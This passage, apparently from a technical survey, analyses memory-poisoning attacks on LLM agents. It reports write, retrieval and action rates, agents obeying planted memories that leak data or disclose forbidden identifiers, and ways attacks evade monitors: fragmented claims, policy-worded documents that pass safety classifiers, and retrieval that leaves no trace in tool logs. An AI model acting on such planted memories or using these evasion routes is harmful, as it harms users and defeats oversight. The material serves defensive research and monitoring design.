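The paper's abstract highlights two of these results: the 99.8% write rate for GPT-5.5, and that agents took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of cases. The 60–89% range is the last column of the table, so it applies to related tasks after retrieval. (The introduction calls it a retrieval rate, which appears to be a mistake.) On unrelated tasks, agents acted on the memory in 6–17% of cases, even though it was in their context. Across related and unrelated tasks combined, they acted on it in 546 of 1,200 runs, or 45.5%.

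A model may store poisoned text readily but use it less readily. GPT-5.5 stored almost every conversational memory but used only about half of them, while Sonnet 4.6 stored fewer and used a larger share. Memories meant to leak data were among the hardest to plant, but once they were in the context, every model acted on them more often than on any other type, at rates from 44% to 67%. A model's refusal to write a dangerous memory is therefore weak evidence that it would ignore the same memory if it arrived by another route, such as a direct edit to the store.

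Most of the models also gave little sign that they had noticed a planted memory. Of the 94 runs where Gemini 3.1 Pro did not act on the memory, it openly refused in one and nearly always carried on with the task in the rest. Sonnet 4.6 openly refused in 49 of 134 such runs. When a model doesn't act on an entry and doesn't mention it, the entry stays in the store, and a later request may match it better.

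A write rate applies to a model in a particular setup, so a team can't look up the rate for a vendor's model and assume it holds for its own agent. GPT-5.5's rate fell when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. In another setup, a separate model selected what to save after seeing only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so the false memory had to appear in the reply before it could be saved. This lowered the write rate in every case in the table; for GPT-5.5 on conversational goals, it fell to 75%. Changing the second model moved the average write rate across assistants from 24.3% to 63.8%.

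The researchers also tried some attacks on the public websites of three assistants. The false memory was stored in 24 of 25 cases each on ChatGPT and Claude, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi. They chose these cases from attacks that had already succeeded, so the results confirm that the problem exists in real products but do not estimate how often an attack would work there.

### The defences they tried

Four of the defences changed the prompt. The first added a short warning against saving things just because a document says to. The second improved that warning automatically by showing its failures to another model. The third marked documents as untrusted, and the fourth combined the short warning with the marking.

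The short warning reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's write rate on conversational goals to zero but left GPT-5.4's at 96.8%. The improved warning brought every model's rate down to 6.2% or less. The researchers then developed a new attack with the defence switched on. Against this attack, the write rate under the improved warning rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5, 25.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 64.6% for Kimi K2.6, but stayed at zero for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Testing Kimi only against the old attack would have underestimated its write rate by a factor of ten.

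Neither warning interfered with ordinary use. When users directly asked the models to remember something, the models wrote to memory in 839 of 840 tests, and the saved text matched the request in 95.1%.

The researchers also used a separate model to scan documents before the assistant read them. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, flagged nearly every inserted attack, raised no false alarms and located the inserted text about 96% of the time. This looks promising, but the test used 20 fixed templates rather than the optimised wording from the main experiments. It is unclear how well the scanner would detect attacks from someone who could practise against it.

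### What happens inside the model

The study also examined six open-weight models, whose internal activity can be inspected. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's activations whether the document it was reading contained an attack. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen attacked document above a randomly chosen clean one. The best single-layer probes scored 0.93 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance.

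Successful attacks also drew more of the model's attention than failed ones, but attention alone was not enough. In a limited test, GPT-OSS-20B gave the inserted text a noticeable share of its attention but stored none of the false memories. The researchers conclude that for an attack to succeed, the model must also wrongly treat the text as an instruction to carry out.

As a defence, a probe is limited by its need for access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model through an ordinary interface usually lacks. Probes did no better than chance when the researchers moved them to another model using a simple alignment of the two models' activations, although a more careful alignment raised the scores to 0.74–0.85. Because the comparison documents were clean, a probe may partly be detecting any inserted request, malicious or not. The analysis covers the moment the memory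 is written, so it does not explain why a model later acts on it.

### False successes in MemoryGraft

Srivastava and He studied imitation with DataInterpreter, an agent in the MetaGPT framework that writes and runs code to analyse data. It ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The attacker gives the agent a documentation file containing runnable code. When the agent runs the code, it builds a store of 110 task records that persists across sessions. A hundred of the records describe sound practice. The other ten recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation or uploading data to an outside server, but are labelled validated and safe.

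The researchers then gave the agent 12 ordinary requests about tasks such as cleaning data and writing reports. For each request, the agent retrieved the top three records by shared words and the top three by embedding similarity, and merged the two lists. Of the 48 records it retrieved, 23 (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9.1% of the store.

Merging the lists helped the attacker because a poisoned record had to rank high on only one of the two measures. The attacker had also written each shortcut to resemble a common task. As in PoisonedRAG, the poisoned records competed only with the few sound records on the same subject.

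The experiment was small, and its design favoured the attack. The researchers wrote both the records and the requests, and every record in the store came from the attacker's file. The attack also works only if the agent runs code it finds in documentation, which a better-configured agent might refuse to do.

A more serious gap is that the paper reports numbers only for retrieval. Its conclusion says that the agent adopted unsafe shortcuts, but the paper doesn't report how often. The 47.9% figure is the share of retrieved records that were poisoned, not the share of requests for which the agent retrieved a poisoned record. The agent could have received at least one poisoned record for many more than half of the requests.

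### Multiplying the stages

The end-to-end rate is the probability that an attempt leads to a harmful answer or action in a given later session. All three stages have to succeed. If $W$ means that the system stores the entry, $R$ that the agent retrieves it in the later session and $A$ that it then acts on it, the rate is

$$P(W \cap R \cap A) = P(W) \times P(R \mid W) \times P(A \mid W, R).$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so the retrieval rate counts only entries that the system stored, and the action rate counts only sessions in which the agent retrieved one. With those denominators, the product is exact even if the stages influence one another.

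*Hidden in Memory* includes an analysis of this kind for five of its models. It follows each attempt through all the stages and keeps failed writes in the denominator. These are the results for agent actions on related tasks:

| Model | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Acted on, if retrieved | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |
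| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 100% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66.0% |

On unrelated tasks, the end-to-end rate was between 0% and 5%. The 3% rate for Sonnet 4.6 comes from three stored memories, all of which the agent acted on.

Rates from separate tests are harder to combine. The write rate for GPT-5.4 is 81% in this analysis, which uses a single version of the attack, but 97% in the main results. Multiplying the main results for that model gives an end-to-end rate of about 79%, compared with the 63% measured here. Combining rates from different papers is riskier still. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) links published results into longer attack chains but explicitly does not assume that success probabilities carry over from one experiment to another. MemSecBench,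 a benchmark described by Lin and colleagues, avoids part of the problem by starting its later tests from a memory state with a verified write.

A team also needs to know how often the same behaviour occurs without the entry. If the purchasing assistant recommends Supplier S in 70% of the sessions that retrieve the poisoned note, and in 5% of the same sessions with the note removed, the note raises the rate by 65 percentage points.

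### From one session to ten

Suppose that in tests of the purchasing assistant, 95% of attempts store the note, 40% of later sessions retrieve it and the assistant acts on it in 70% of those. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume it would never have behaved this way without the note. For one later session, the end-to-end rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.40 \times 0.70 = 0.266,$$

or about 27%.

Now consider ten later sessions. The write happens once, so only retrieval and action are repeated. If the note is in memory, each session has a $0.40 \times 0.70 = 0.28$ chance of a harmful action and a 0.72 chance of passing without one. If the sessions are independent, the probability of at least one harmful action is

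$$0.95 \times (1 - 0.72^{10}) \approx 0.91.$$

Treating the sessions as ten independent attempts at 26.6% each gives slightly more than 95%, which is impossible because the note is stored in only 95% of cases.

Even the correct calculation assumes that sessions are independent, which is often false because employees tend to repeat the same kinds of work. If 40% of them always order furniture and always retrieve the note, while the other 60% never do, the rate for one session is still 27%. But the probability that a randomly chosen employee sees at least one harmful action in ten sessions is only about 40%, because the other 60% are never exposed. If the assistant also responded to the note the same way in all of an employee's sessions, the figure would stay at 27% however many sessions the employee held.

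A shared memory also makes users' risks dependent on each other, because a note that gets in exposes everyone who asks a related question at once. With the same rates and 200 sessions a day, the company would have a 5% chance of no harmful actions and a 95% chance of about 56 a day, rather than a small, steady amount of harm from each attempt. Matsuoka makes a similar point about organisations that deploy many copies of an agent with the same hidden instruction, where exposure is correlated and the usual assumption that failures are independent does not hold.

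The rates can also change over time. DataInterpreter saves tasks that it judges successful, so if it imitates a false record, it may save a new one with the same shortcut. This second record would come from a genuine task and could be harder to recognise as poisoned. Lin and colleagues mention research on attacks that later memory updates renew in this way. But an employee might notice the odd recommendation and correct the note, or newer entries might push it out of the results. To find out which effect is stronger, a team would have to run realistic sessions one after another on the same memory and let the agent keep writing to it.

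### When a headline rate misleads

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success of up to 76.6% on MemoryOS, a system that stores conversations in several layers. The attacker interacts with the agent only once but needs full access to the underlying model. Lin and colleagues point out that the 76.6% counts only queries for which the system retrieved the poisoned entry, which Tian and colleagues report happened for at most 35.4% of queries on the target topic. Even if both maxima came from the same test, the attack would succeed on about 27% of queries on that topic.

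A conditional rate is still useful for estimating what would happen if an attacker found a better way to get the entry retrieved, or if the agent loaded its whole memory into every session. It misleads readers who mistake it for the overall risk. The Sonnet 4.6 results are the extreme case, since the same data give both a 100% action rate and a 3% end-to-end rate.

Tests on a nearly empty memory can mislead in the other direction by making retrieval look easier than it would be after deployment. If the purchasing assistant retrieves five notes per request and its test memory holds only five, it will retrieve the poisoned one every time, even when the request is for printer paper. In a memory with 3,000 notes, 60 of them about furniture, the poisoned note would have to outrank nearly all of those 60 to be retrieved for a chair order.

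A memory that is merely small may have a similar effect. When *Hidden in Memory* tested embedding search on stores of 40 to 60 entries, the top five results included the planted agent instruction for 98–99% of unrelated requests. The researchers attribute this to the general similarity between requests to an agent and stored instructions about how an agent should work. But the stores may also have held few other entries of that kind. A company's memory might contain hundreds of operating instructions, any of which could take one of the five places, so the retrieval rate has to be measured on a memory of realistic size and content.

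## What runtime monitors can and cannot see

In a test before release, the team knows which entry is poisoned and chooses a request that should retrieve it. After release, the team doesn't know which entries are poisoned or which requests will retrieve them, so it has to rely on its monitors. A poisoned entry may leave a clear record in one log and none in another.

### Five monitors and one poisoned note

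The purchasing assistant saved its note about Supplier S while comparing printers and retrieved it three weeks later for a chair request. Five kinds of monitor could have been running. An input filter checks text before the model reads it. A tool-call log lists the agent's requests to other software. An output check examines an answer or proposed action before it takes effect. A retrieval log lists the entries the system put into the context for each request. A write log lists every change to the memory or the index.

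| Monitor | What it records when the assistant saves the note | What it records when the chair request retrieves the note |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The altered product sheet, if the filter covers web pages | An ordinary request for chairs |
| Tool-call log | A page visit, plus the write if the agent saves notes through a tool | A supplier search, plus the retrieval if the agent looks up notes through a tool |
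| Output check | A correct comparison of printers | A recommendation of a real vendor |
| Retrieval log | Nothing about the new note | The note, its rank and its source |
| Write log | The note, its time and its source | Nothing new, but the earlier record is still there |

Monitors that judge only actions and answers get no signal from memory poisoning, because both look normal when the assistant saves the note and when it recommends the chair. A system that logs writes and retrievals with their provenance has a record of the note from the day the assistant saves it, and a second record that connects the note to the chair recommendation.

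But logging a note does not flag it as suspicious. If the assistant saves one note per session, the write log grows by 200 notes a day, and this note reads like a genuine company preference. Only the source field makes it suspicious. The software has to fill in that field rather than rely on the assistant, which may confuse its sources, as Dash and colleagues describe. The software can at least list every page, message and tool result that was in the context when the assistant wrote the note. That list would include the product sheet and several harmless sources.

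Input filters are the only one of the five that could stop the attack before anything reaches memory, but they raise many false alarms. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, compared eight families of defence in 3,249 sessions with three model families. They studied stored conversation history, which the software feeds back to the model at every turn and which an attacker may be able to alter. The classic pattern-based filters flagged 35–50% of harmless sessions. Defences designed to catch direct instructions worked perfectly when the instructions had recognisable markers. When the researchers rephrased the instructions without those markers, the models adopted false claims in 47.7–49.5% of cases, about as often as with no defence.

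Checking the store for unauthorised changes worked much better. The system saves a hash of the text when it stores it, then checks the text against that hash when reading it back. Giovanny and colleagues altered the stored history 126 times for each model, and this check detected every alteration without a false alarm. It would also detect a script overwriting an agent's memory files, as in the MemoryTrap attack, unless the script could also change the stored hashes. It would not detect the note on Supplier S, because the assistant saved that note through the normal route and its hash is valid.

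In the same study, none of the checks flagged a false claim when the researchers split it into several fragments, each harmless on its own. Whether the fragments changed the model's behaviour depended on the model and on how the researchers had built the attack. Giovanny and colleagues recommend monitoring what the fragments add up to over a whole session.

### When the log includes the retrieval

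Many teams log tool calls but keep no separate log of retrievals. Jun Wen Leong's *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* examines what such a team can learn about an attack.

What a runtime monitor can see depends on how memory reaches the model. Some agents, such as OpenClaw, call a tool to look up a fact, and the call appears in the log. With others, such as HERMES, the framework (the software around the model) adds entries to the context without the agent calling a tool.

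In Leong's main scenario, an attacker's document causes the agent to store a rule about where to send certain emails. In a later session, a user asks the agent to send an email, and the attack succeeds if the agent sends it to an address outside an approved list. If the attacker's address exists only in memory, and the agent can read memory only through a logged tool, the agent has to call that tool before it sends the email. A successful attack must therefore leave a retrieval followed by a send in the log, and Leong treats this sequence as the attack's signature.

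In all 289 successful attacks in the experiments, the agent retrieved something from memory before taking the harmful action. The attacks covered 87 scenario configurations, four models, two ways of searching memory and two ways of leaking information (email and document sharing). Leong calls the logical part of the claim "close to analytic", since it nearly follows from the assumptions. The experiments mainly confirm that the assumptions held in these set-ups. Those assumptions could fail elsewhere, for instance if the agent could guess the address from the name of a memory key.

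Zero exceptions in 289 attacks is also weaker statistical evidence than it sounds. Attacks that share a configuration tend to turn out the same way, so Leong counts configurations instead of individual attacks. With no exceptions in $n$ configurations, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the exception rate is

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Each of the eight groups of tests had between 7 and 33 configurations with a successful attack, which gives upper limits from 35% down to 10.4%. Leong had set a threshold of 10% in advance, and no group's upper limit was that low.

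The signature disappeared when the framework supplied the poisoned text. Leong rebuilt the MINJA attack, in which an attacker plants false records through ordinary requests, and ran it on GPT-4.1. The agent fetched the poisoned record in a logged call in all 80 successful attacks when retrieval went through a tool, but in none of 141 when the framework did the retrieval. An attack can therefore succeed without leaving a retrieval in the tool-call log. The tests don't measure how often this happens in deployed systems, because Leong kept the attacker's rule out of the store that the agent's tool could search in the framework tests.

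In a follow-up experiment, Leong kept the rule in the context in every trial and varied only whether the store also held it. The model fetched the rule from the store in 108 of 108 trials when it was there and in 0 of 108 when it was not. This ruled out an earlier version of the paper's suggestion that agents skipped the lookup because the text was already in their context.

Framework retrieval can be made visible to runtime monitors. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, defines retrieval and memory operations as separate types of event, and Leong notes that common retrieval frameworks can produce these records automatically. The records add little data. If the purchasing assistant runs one search per session and receives five chunks from each search, its retrieval log gains 1,000 lines a day. Each line should identify the session, the query, the entry, its rank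 and its source.

Even a complete log records the order of an agent's actions without showing what caused them. In 12 of the 40 successful attacks in one group with framework delivery, the agent looked up harmless facts before sending the email. The log contained the expected sequence of a lookup followed by an email, but the lookup had not supplied the attacker's address. To find out which entry mattered, an investigator would have to read what the agent retrieved and compare it with what it did.

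### Why retrieval before sending is a poor alarm

Ordinary users also ask agents to look something up and send it to someone. In 4,160 runs with 13 models, Leong found the signature in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions, where the agents were using their memory as intended.

A simple rule that flags every session with a retrieval before an email caught 1,879 of 1,919 successful attacks, or about 98%. This sounds good enough to deploy. But suppose that 100 of 10,000 sessions are attacks, and use the lowest of the false-positive rates. The rule raises 98 true alarms and $9{,}900 \times 0.247 \approx 2{,}445$ false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

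$$\frac{98}{98 + 2{,}445} \approx 3.9\%.$$

If 1% of sessions were attacks, 1.7% of alarms would be real at the highest false-positive rate, 57.6%. Leong also concludes that few alarms would be real, and gives 3.85% as the most a team could expect at the same attack rate. A 1% attack rate is high for a company assistant. If one session in a thousand were an attack, only about 0.4% of alarms would be real.

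For the purchasing assistant, with 200 sessions a day and two of them attacks, the rule would produce about 49 false alarms a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the team would have to reduce the false-positive rate to about 1%. These figures combine results from two separate tests. An agent that rarely sends anything after a memory lookup would have fewer false alarms, and a purchasing assistant that writes to suppliers might have more.

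Adding an obvious second condition did not solve the problem. Leong tried flagging emails to recipients outside the organisation, but this rule flagged all 129 legitimate business emails in the test. Requiring both signs together still flagged 45%. Another rule flagged sessions with a save to memory followed by a send. In all 37 successful attacks it flagged, the agent had saved the attacker's text, but the rule also flagged 66.7% of harmless sessions.

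An alarm based on provenance would probably have the same problem. The rule "Flag any purchase influenced by a supplier's text" would catch the chair order, but suppliers write most of the product information the assistant uses. A narrower rule could flag notes that came from a supplier's page and favour the same supplier. Before relying on it, a team would have to run it on ordinary sessions and count how often it fires.

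Leong's work also shows how a detector can look better than it is. A classifier trained on the order and number of tool calls scored an AUROC of 0.99, but the 2,520 sessions contained only 22 distinct patterns of calls, and a lookup table of the usual result for each pattern did as well. The negative examples were sessions in which the agent had been poisoned but the attack failed, so the score is little evidence that the classifier can tell attacks from normal work.

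The study is a single-author preprint, and its latest version withdraws several earlier claims. Leong no longer recommends the signature, even as a first filter before other checks. He has withdrawn every claim to have met the 10% limit. He has also withdrawn a test on newer commercial models because he could not reproduce its numbers from the released files. Nobody has independently replicated the results, but the central finding needs little replication because it follows closely from how the agents work. The false-positive rates depend on what users ask for, so each team should measure its own.

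### Poison written as company policy

A more direct approach is to have a safety classifier read the text at each stage. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested this against documents that look like internal compliance policies. Each document led agents to include identifiers such as customer or patient numbers in reports where the real rules forbade them.

The test system had three agents. One looked up policies, one summarised the obligations, and one wrote the report. All three shared a store of 90 genuine documents, to which the researchers added one of 70 poisoned documents at a time. The attacker needed only permission to upload a file. With GPT-OSS-20B, a poisoned document raised the rate of forbidden disclosures by 69 percentage points on average. With four other open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, the increase was 51 to 64 points. These averages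 leave out five documents that had no measurable effect.

The store did not record who had uploaded a document, so the agents retrieved the false policy the same way they retrieved the real ones. The agents also saved their own reports in the store, so a later session could retrieve the false rule from a report that looked like the company's own work.

The paper's abstract states that four safety classifiers made no detections at 510 checkpoints, but the detailed results show that two of them flagged some content. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports. WildGuard flagged 30% of the final reports and 14% of the documents at upload. At retrieval, WildGuard flagged about 4.5% of the documents for one of the three queries, and the other classifiers flagged none. The paper's captions report no detections at retrieval, but its table of pass rates contradicts them. AprielGuard, which its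 developers trained partly on memory poisoning, flagged nothing at 508 checkpoints, and Granite Guardian also flagged nothing.

Ahad and colleagues built their documents to pass these filters, so the two zeros show that a determined attacker can do this. They can't be used to estimate how many ordinary poisoned policies a filter would miss. The researchers attribute the evasion to the policy wording, and tested this by rewriting five entries as bare commands. WildGuard then blocked four of the five. AprielGuard and Granite Guardian blocked only one each, so the policy wording explains little of their failure, at least in such a small test.

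A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would have found more than the classifiers, which read only the final report. In 59 of the 65 cases where the document had an effect, GPT-OSS-20B cited the false policy in its reasoning before it complied. In the other six, it complied without citing the document. This model exposes its reasoning in a separate field, but a company may not get that field from a commercial provider.

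### Keeping the source attached

Labels that mark text as untrusted can help only if they persist between sessions. FIDES, an earlier defence, tracks such labels within a session. Ahad and colleagues found that it lost the label in 101 of 110 tests when the system saved a document and read it back in a new session, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

In an alternative defense, the software stored the label with the document. When an agent retrieved a document labelled as external, the software removed any instructions about which data fields to include. This blocked 107 of 110 attacks. In some health-care cases, the software removed the instruction but the model still included patient identifiers, because the earlier reports in the store contained many of them.

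The defence also has two weaknesses that matter for logging. If an agent summarises an external document, the summary counts as internal and loses the warning. The software also recognises instructions by their form, so an attacker can reword them to avoid detection. To deal with the first weakness, a log would have to record each summary's sources as well as the agent that wrote it.

A monitor might still detect some of these documents from a retrieval log with no source labels. To influence all three agents, a poisoned document had to appear in the results for three different queries, while no genuine document appeared for more than one. A monitor that measured how broadly each document was retrieved separated the two groups perfectly. The test was easy because it used only 90 background documents and three types of query. In the purchasing assistant's index, a genuine document such as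 the standard terms of purchase could appear for many kinds of request. Ahad and colleagues also concede that an attacker could use several narrow documents instead of one broad one.

The published scores also need checking. The paper defines breadth as an average of cosine distances between queries. For three queries, this average cannot exceed 1.5, because three directions can all be at most 120 degrees apart, but the reported scores for poisoned documents go up to 1.54.

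### Blaming the model for a poisoned memory

Even when a monitor catches a forbidden disclosure, the team may misidentify the cause. *The Misattribution Gap* is named for this problem. If the team blames the model and retrains or replaces it, the poisoned document stays in the store and the disclosures return.

Ahad and colleagues tested three automated methods that use an agent's logs to find the source of a failure. They applied each method to 64 failures caused by a poisoned document. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed 32 to the memory and 32 to the model, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous. The abstract reports only that the system confidently attributed the failure to the model in every case, but this is true of only one of the three methods.

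The paper also offers a proof that no audit of the model's behaviour can distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model, because any session log from an agent with a poisoned memory could also have come from a misaligned model with a clean memory. This is convincing for an investigator who can only read logs of what the agent did, but it does not apply to one who can change the memory and run the task again. The researchers tested a form of this, called counterfactual replay, by removing retrieved documents one at a time and repeating the task. They identified the responsible document in 21 of 24 usable cases and made no false accusations in 14 harmless scenarios.

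The paper wrongly claims that 31 organisations in field data were caught in this cycle of retraining and repeated failure. The figure comes from Microsoft's study of promotional links, in which the 31 companies were trying to influence other people's assistants. It is unknown how often companies have retrained a model because of a poisoned memory.

### Scoring each memory before the agent acts

Replaying a task shows which entry changed the agent's behaviour, but doing this for every entry takes too long while a user waits. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does the replays in advance and uses the results to train a model that makes a quick prediction at runtime. It is the strongest challenge to the idea that a runtime monitor cannot recognise poisoning in a single session.

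To create the training data, the researchers stop a recorded task just before an action. They let the agent continue with its original memories, then return to the same point and continue with one memory neutralised. A language model does the neutralising by rewriting the memory to remove suspected harmful instructions while keeping useful facts. The researchers then ask four questions:

- Did the agent's next action change?
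- Did a successful attack stop succeeding?
- Did a policy violation disappear?
- Did a failed task now succeed?

They repeat the comparison three times and take the majority answer to each question. They then train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the four answers from the task, the history so far and the retrieved memories, all of which are available before the action. At runtime, the highest of the model's four predictions for each memory is that memory's risk score. If the score is above a threshold, a larger model rewrites the memory before the agent uses it.

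This differs from an ordinary content filter in that its training labels come from observed changes in behaviour and its score depends on the current task. Considering the task helps a good deal, because a note that is harmless in one session can be decisive in another. When Pan and colleagues removed the task history from the input, performance dropped on all three of their detection benchmarks, and shuffling the history made it worse still.

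The table gives results for an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Recall is the share of harmful memories that DriftGuard caught when Pan and colleagues allowed it to flag 10% of the other memories. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Benchmark | Retrieved memories that changed behaviour harmfully | Recall at 10% false positives | Alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 66.8% | 31% |
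| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 72.6% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55.2% | 19% |

The strongest alternative to DriftGuard, Claude Opus 5 with worked examples in its prompt, caught 53.2%, 56.2% and 39.8%. DriftGuard also did better with the other two agents tested.

A much larger share of alarms was real in these benchmarks than the 3.9% for Leong's rule, but the benchmarks also contained far more poison than a normal memory would. If 1% of retrieved memories were harmful, about 5% of alarms would be real at the recall measured on MPBench. The false-positive rate applies to each memory rather than each session, so an agent that retrieves four memories per search would have at least one false alarm in about 34% of its searches, if the errors were independent.

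DriftGuard only rewrites the memory, so a false alarm is less of a burden than in a system where an employee has to investigate it. In live tests under attack, Pan and colleagues chose a threshold for each benchmark from separate validation data. The next table shows attack success without and with DriftGuard. Mem2ActBench tests the use of memory in tool tasks, STATE-Bench covers long workflows, and DBBench covers database operations.

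| Attack | Mem2ActBench | STATE-Bench | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open commands in memory | 46.7% → 5.3% | 21.5% → 5.3% | 26.1% → 6.0% |
| False past tasks (MemoryGraft) | 48.3% → 4.2% | 22.6% → 6.0% | 19.7% → 4.8% |
| Dormant memories (from *Hidden in Memory*) | 77.4% → 3.3% | 23.4% → 6.2% | 35.8% → 5.5% |

The agents also completed more of their real tasks. Under the first attack on Mem2ActBench, task success rose from 47.7% to 77.3%. These tests all involved poisoned memory, so they do not measure how often a rewrite would damage a good memory in normal use. That risk is real, because task success collapsed when the researchers set the threshold so low that DriftGuard rewrote nearly everything.

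At runtime DriftGuard added 1.52 seconds and 986 tokens per task. A-MemGuard, the next most effective defence, added 6.19 seconds and 2,603 tokens. Rewriting accounted for about 80% of DriftGuard's delay, and the scoring was quick. Running the replays live would have taken about 20 times as long. Most of the work comes earlier, when a team prepares the training data. The Mem2ActBench training set has 7,251 labelled memories, so three comparisons for each required at least 21,753 replays with a neutralised memory. A company would also need a test environment where it could restart its agent from any point without placing real orders.

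### Unseen attacks and weak influences

Pan and colleagues report some evidence that the method carries over to other models. It worked with three agents, and they built versions of the scoring model from three families of language models. In each family, the larger versions beat Claude Opus 5, but the smallest Llama and Falcon versions did not.

The DriftGuard paper does not report testing the finished system on a type of attack left out of its training data. It acknowledges that rewriting flagged memories may not remain safe under new attacks or in other domains. The evaluation also did not let an attacker practise against DriftGuard. In *Hidden in Memory*, a new attack developed against a defensive prompt raised one model's write rate about tenfold, so the low success rates in the table may not hold against an attacker who can adapt to DriftGuard in the same way.

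Still, the results show that detecting memory poisoning doesn't always require comparing many sessions. That would be necessary only if each harmful action looked normal on its own. DriftGuard is trained to predict how an action would differ without a particular memory, and that difference exists within one session. In tests over 20 sessions, the damage from the policy documents in *The Misattribution Gap* had levelled off by the fifth.

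However, DriftGuard does nothing during the conditioning phase, because it scores only memories that the agent has retrieved. It would also have trouble with the note about Supplier S. To produce a useful training label, the rewriting model has to treat the note as possibly harmful, and "the company prefers Supplier S" contains no obvious attack. If the rewrite keeps the preference, the replay shows no change and the note counts as safe. If the rewrite removes it, the assistant may choose another supplier, but removing a genuine preference would have the same effect. A replay can measure how much a note influences the assistant, but judging whether that influence is appropriate requires knowing where the note came from and who approved it.

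Weak influences are another problem. Suppose a note changes the recommendation in 30% of replays. If the replays are independent, the chance that at least two of three show a change is

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 \approx 0.22.$$

The majority vote would therefore record no change about 78% of the time, and the scoring model would mostly learn to rate notes like this one as harmless. The method also neutralises one memory at a time, so it can miss a group of notes that change the agent's behaviour only in combination. In a busy shared memory, either kind of influence could alter many recommendations while each note's score stayed low, so a team would have to look for the change across many sessions.

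## Detecting poisoning from drift over many sessions

A poisoned note can change how often the purchasing assistant recommends a supplier without making any single session look wrong. The assistant normally recommends Supplier S in 5% of its 200 daily sessions, or about ten a day. Suppose the note raises this to 5.95%, or about twelve a day. The daily count normally has a standard deviation of about three, so a day with twelve is unremarkable. The weekly count would rise from about 70 to 83, but chance alone would produce a week that high about once every twenty weeks. Detecting a change this small reliably takes more than a month of counts.

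Long-window drift detection counts selected behaviours over many sessions and tests whether their rates have changed. It requires neither access to the memory nor a theory of what a poisoned entry looks like. Despite its name, DriftGuard (Pan et al.) uses a different method, scoring individual retrieved memories.

### Choosing what to count

The team should count behaviours that an attacker might want to change and that ordinary software can detect. For the purchasing assistant, these could include the share of recommendations going to each supplier, orders placed with fewer than three quotations, and messages to addresses outside the approved list. If a language model counts them, an update to that model can shift the counts even if the assistant's behaviour hasn't changed.

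Next, the team should measure the rate of each behaviour over a period when it has good reason to trust the memory, and keep those rates as a fixed baseline. Many dashboards instead compare each month with the previous one, so a slow attack can go undetected indefinitely. If the share for Supplier S rose by 0.2 percentage points a month, it would go from 5% to 8% in 15 months. But the difference between two months of 6,000 sessions each has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so each monthly rise would look like noise.

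The last choice is the window, the number of sessions to collect before running the test. A longer window catches smaller changes but gives the attacker more time. The team can calculate the length it needs from the smallest change it wants to catch.

### How many sessions a test needs

Let $p_0$ be the baseline rate and $r$ the share of sessions in which the agent retrieves the poisoned entry. Let $a$ be the probability that the entry, once retrieved, changes a session that would otherwise have gone differently. The new rate is

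$$p_1 = p_0 + r \, a \, (1 - p_0).$$

The formula includes the factor $(1 - p_0)$ because the entry can't add a recommendation of Supplier S to a session that would have had one anyway. The formula assumes that sessions that retrieve the entry have the same baseline rate as other sessions.

A team can estimate $a$ by running the same requests with and without an entry. In the earlier example, the rates were 70% with the note and 5% without it, so $a$ is $(0.70 - 0.05)/0.95$, or about 0.68. The examples below use 50%, a little lower than the 60% average activation rate that *When Agents Remember Too Much* reports for an attack called GhostWriter across several agents and models.

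Published retrieval rates are less useful for estimating $r$. GhostWriter's entries were retrieved in about 94% of tests with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, but those were tests of the attack, and most sessions at a real company concern other topics. If 5% of the assistant's sessions are furniture requests and 40% of those retrieve the note, $r$ is 2%.

For a one-sided test against a known baseline, the required number of sessions is approximately

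$$n = \left( \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0} \right)^2.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the significance level (the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed), and $1-\beta$ is the power (the chance of an alarm when the rate really has risen to $p_1$). With 1% significance and 90% power, the two $z$ values, which come from the normal distribution, are 2.326 and 1.282. For $p_0 = 5\%$, $r = 2\%$ and $a = 50\%$, the new rate is 5.95%, and

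$$n = \left( \frac{2.326 \times 0.2179 + 1.282 \times 0.2366}{0.0095} \right)^2 \approx 7{,}300.$$

The table shows how the result depends on retrieval, with $a$ still at 50%.

| Sessions that retrieve the note | New rate | Sessions needed | Time at 200 a day | Sessions altered by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% | 8% | about 800 | 4 days | about 24 |
| 2% | 5.95% | about 7,300 | 36 days | about 70 |
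| 0.2% | 5.095% | about 690,000 | over nine years | about 660 |

The number of sessions needed for detection grows roughly as $1/r^2$, so an entry retrieved a tenth as often takes nearly a hundred times as long to detect. It also does more total damage before the test can find it. But a note retrieved in 40% of sessions with $a$ at 70% would raise the rate to about 32%, or 63 recommendations a day instead of ten, and anyone looking at a daily total would notice.

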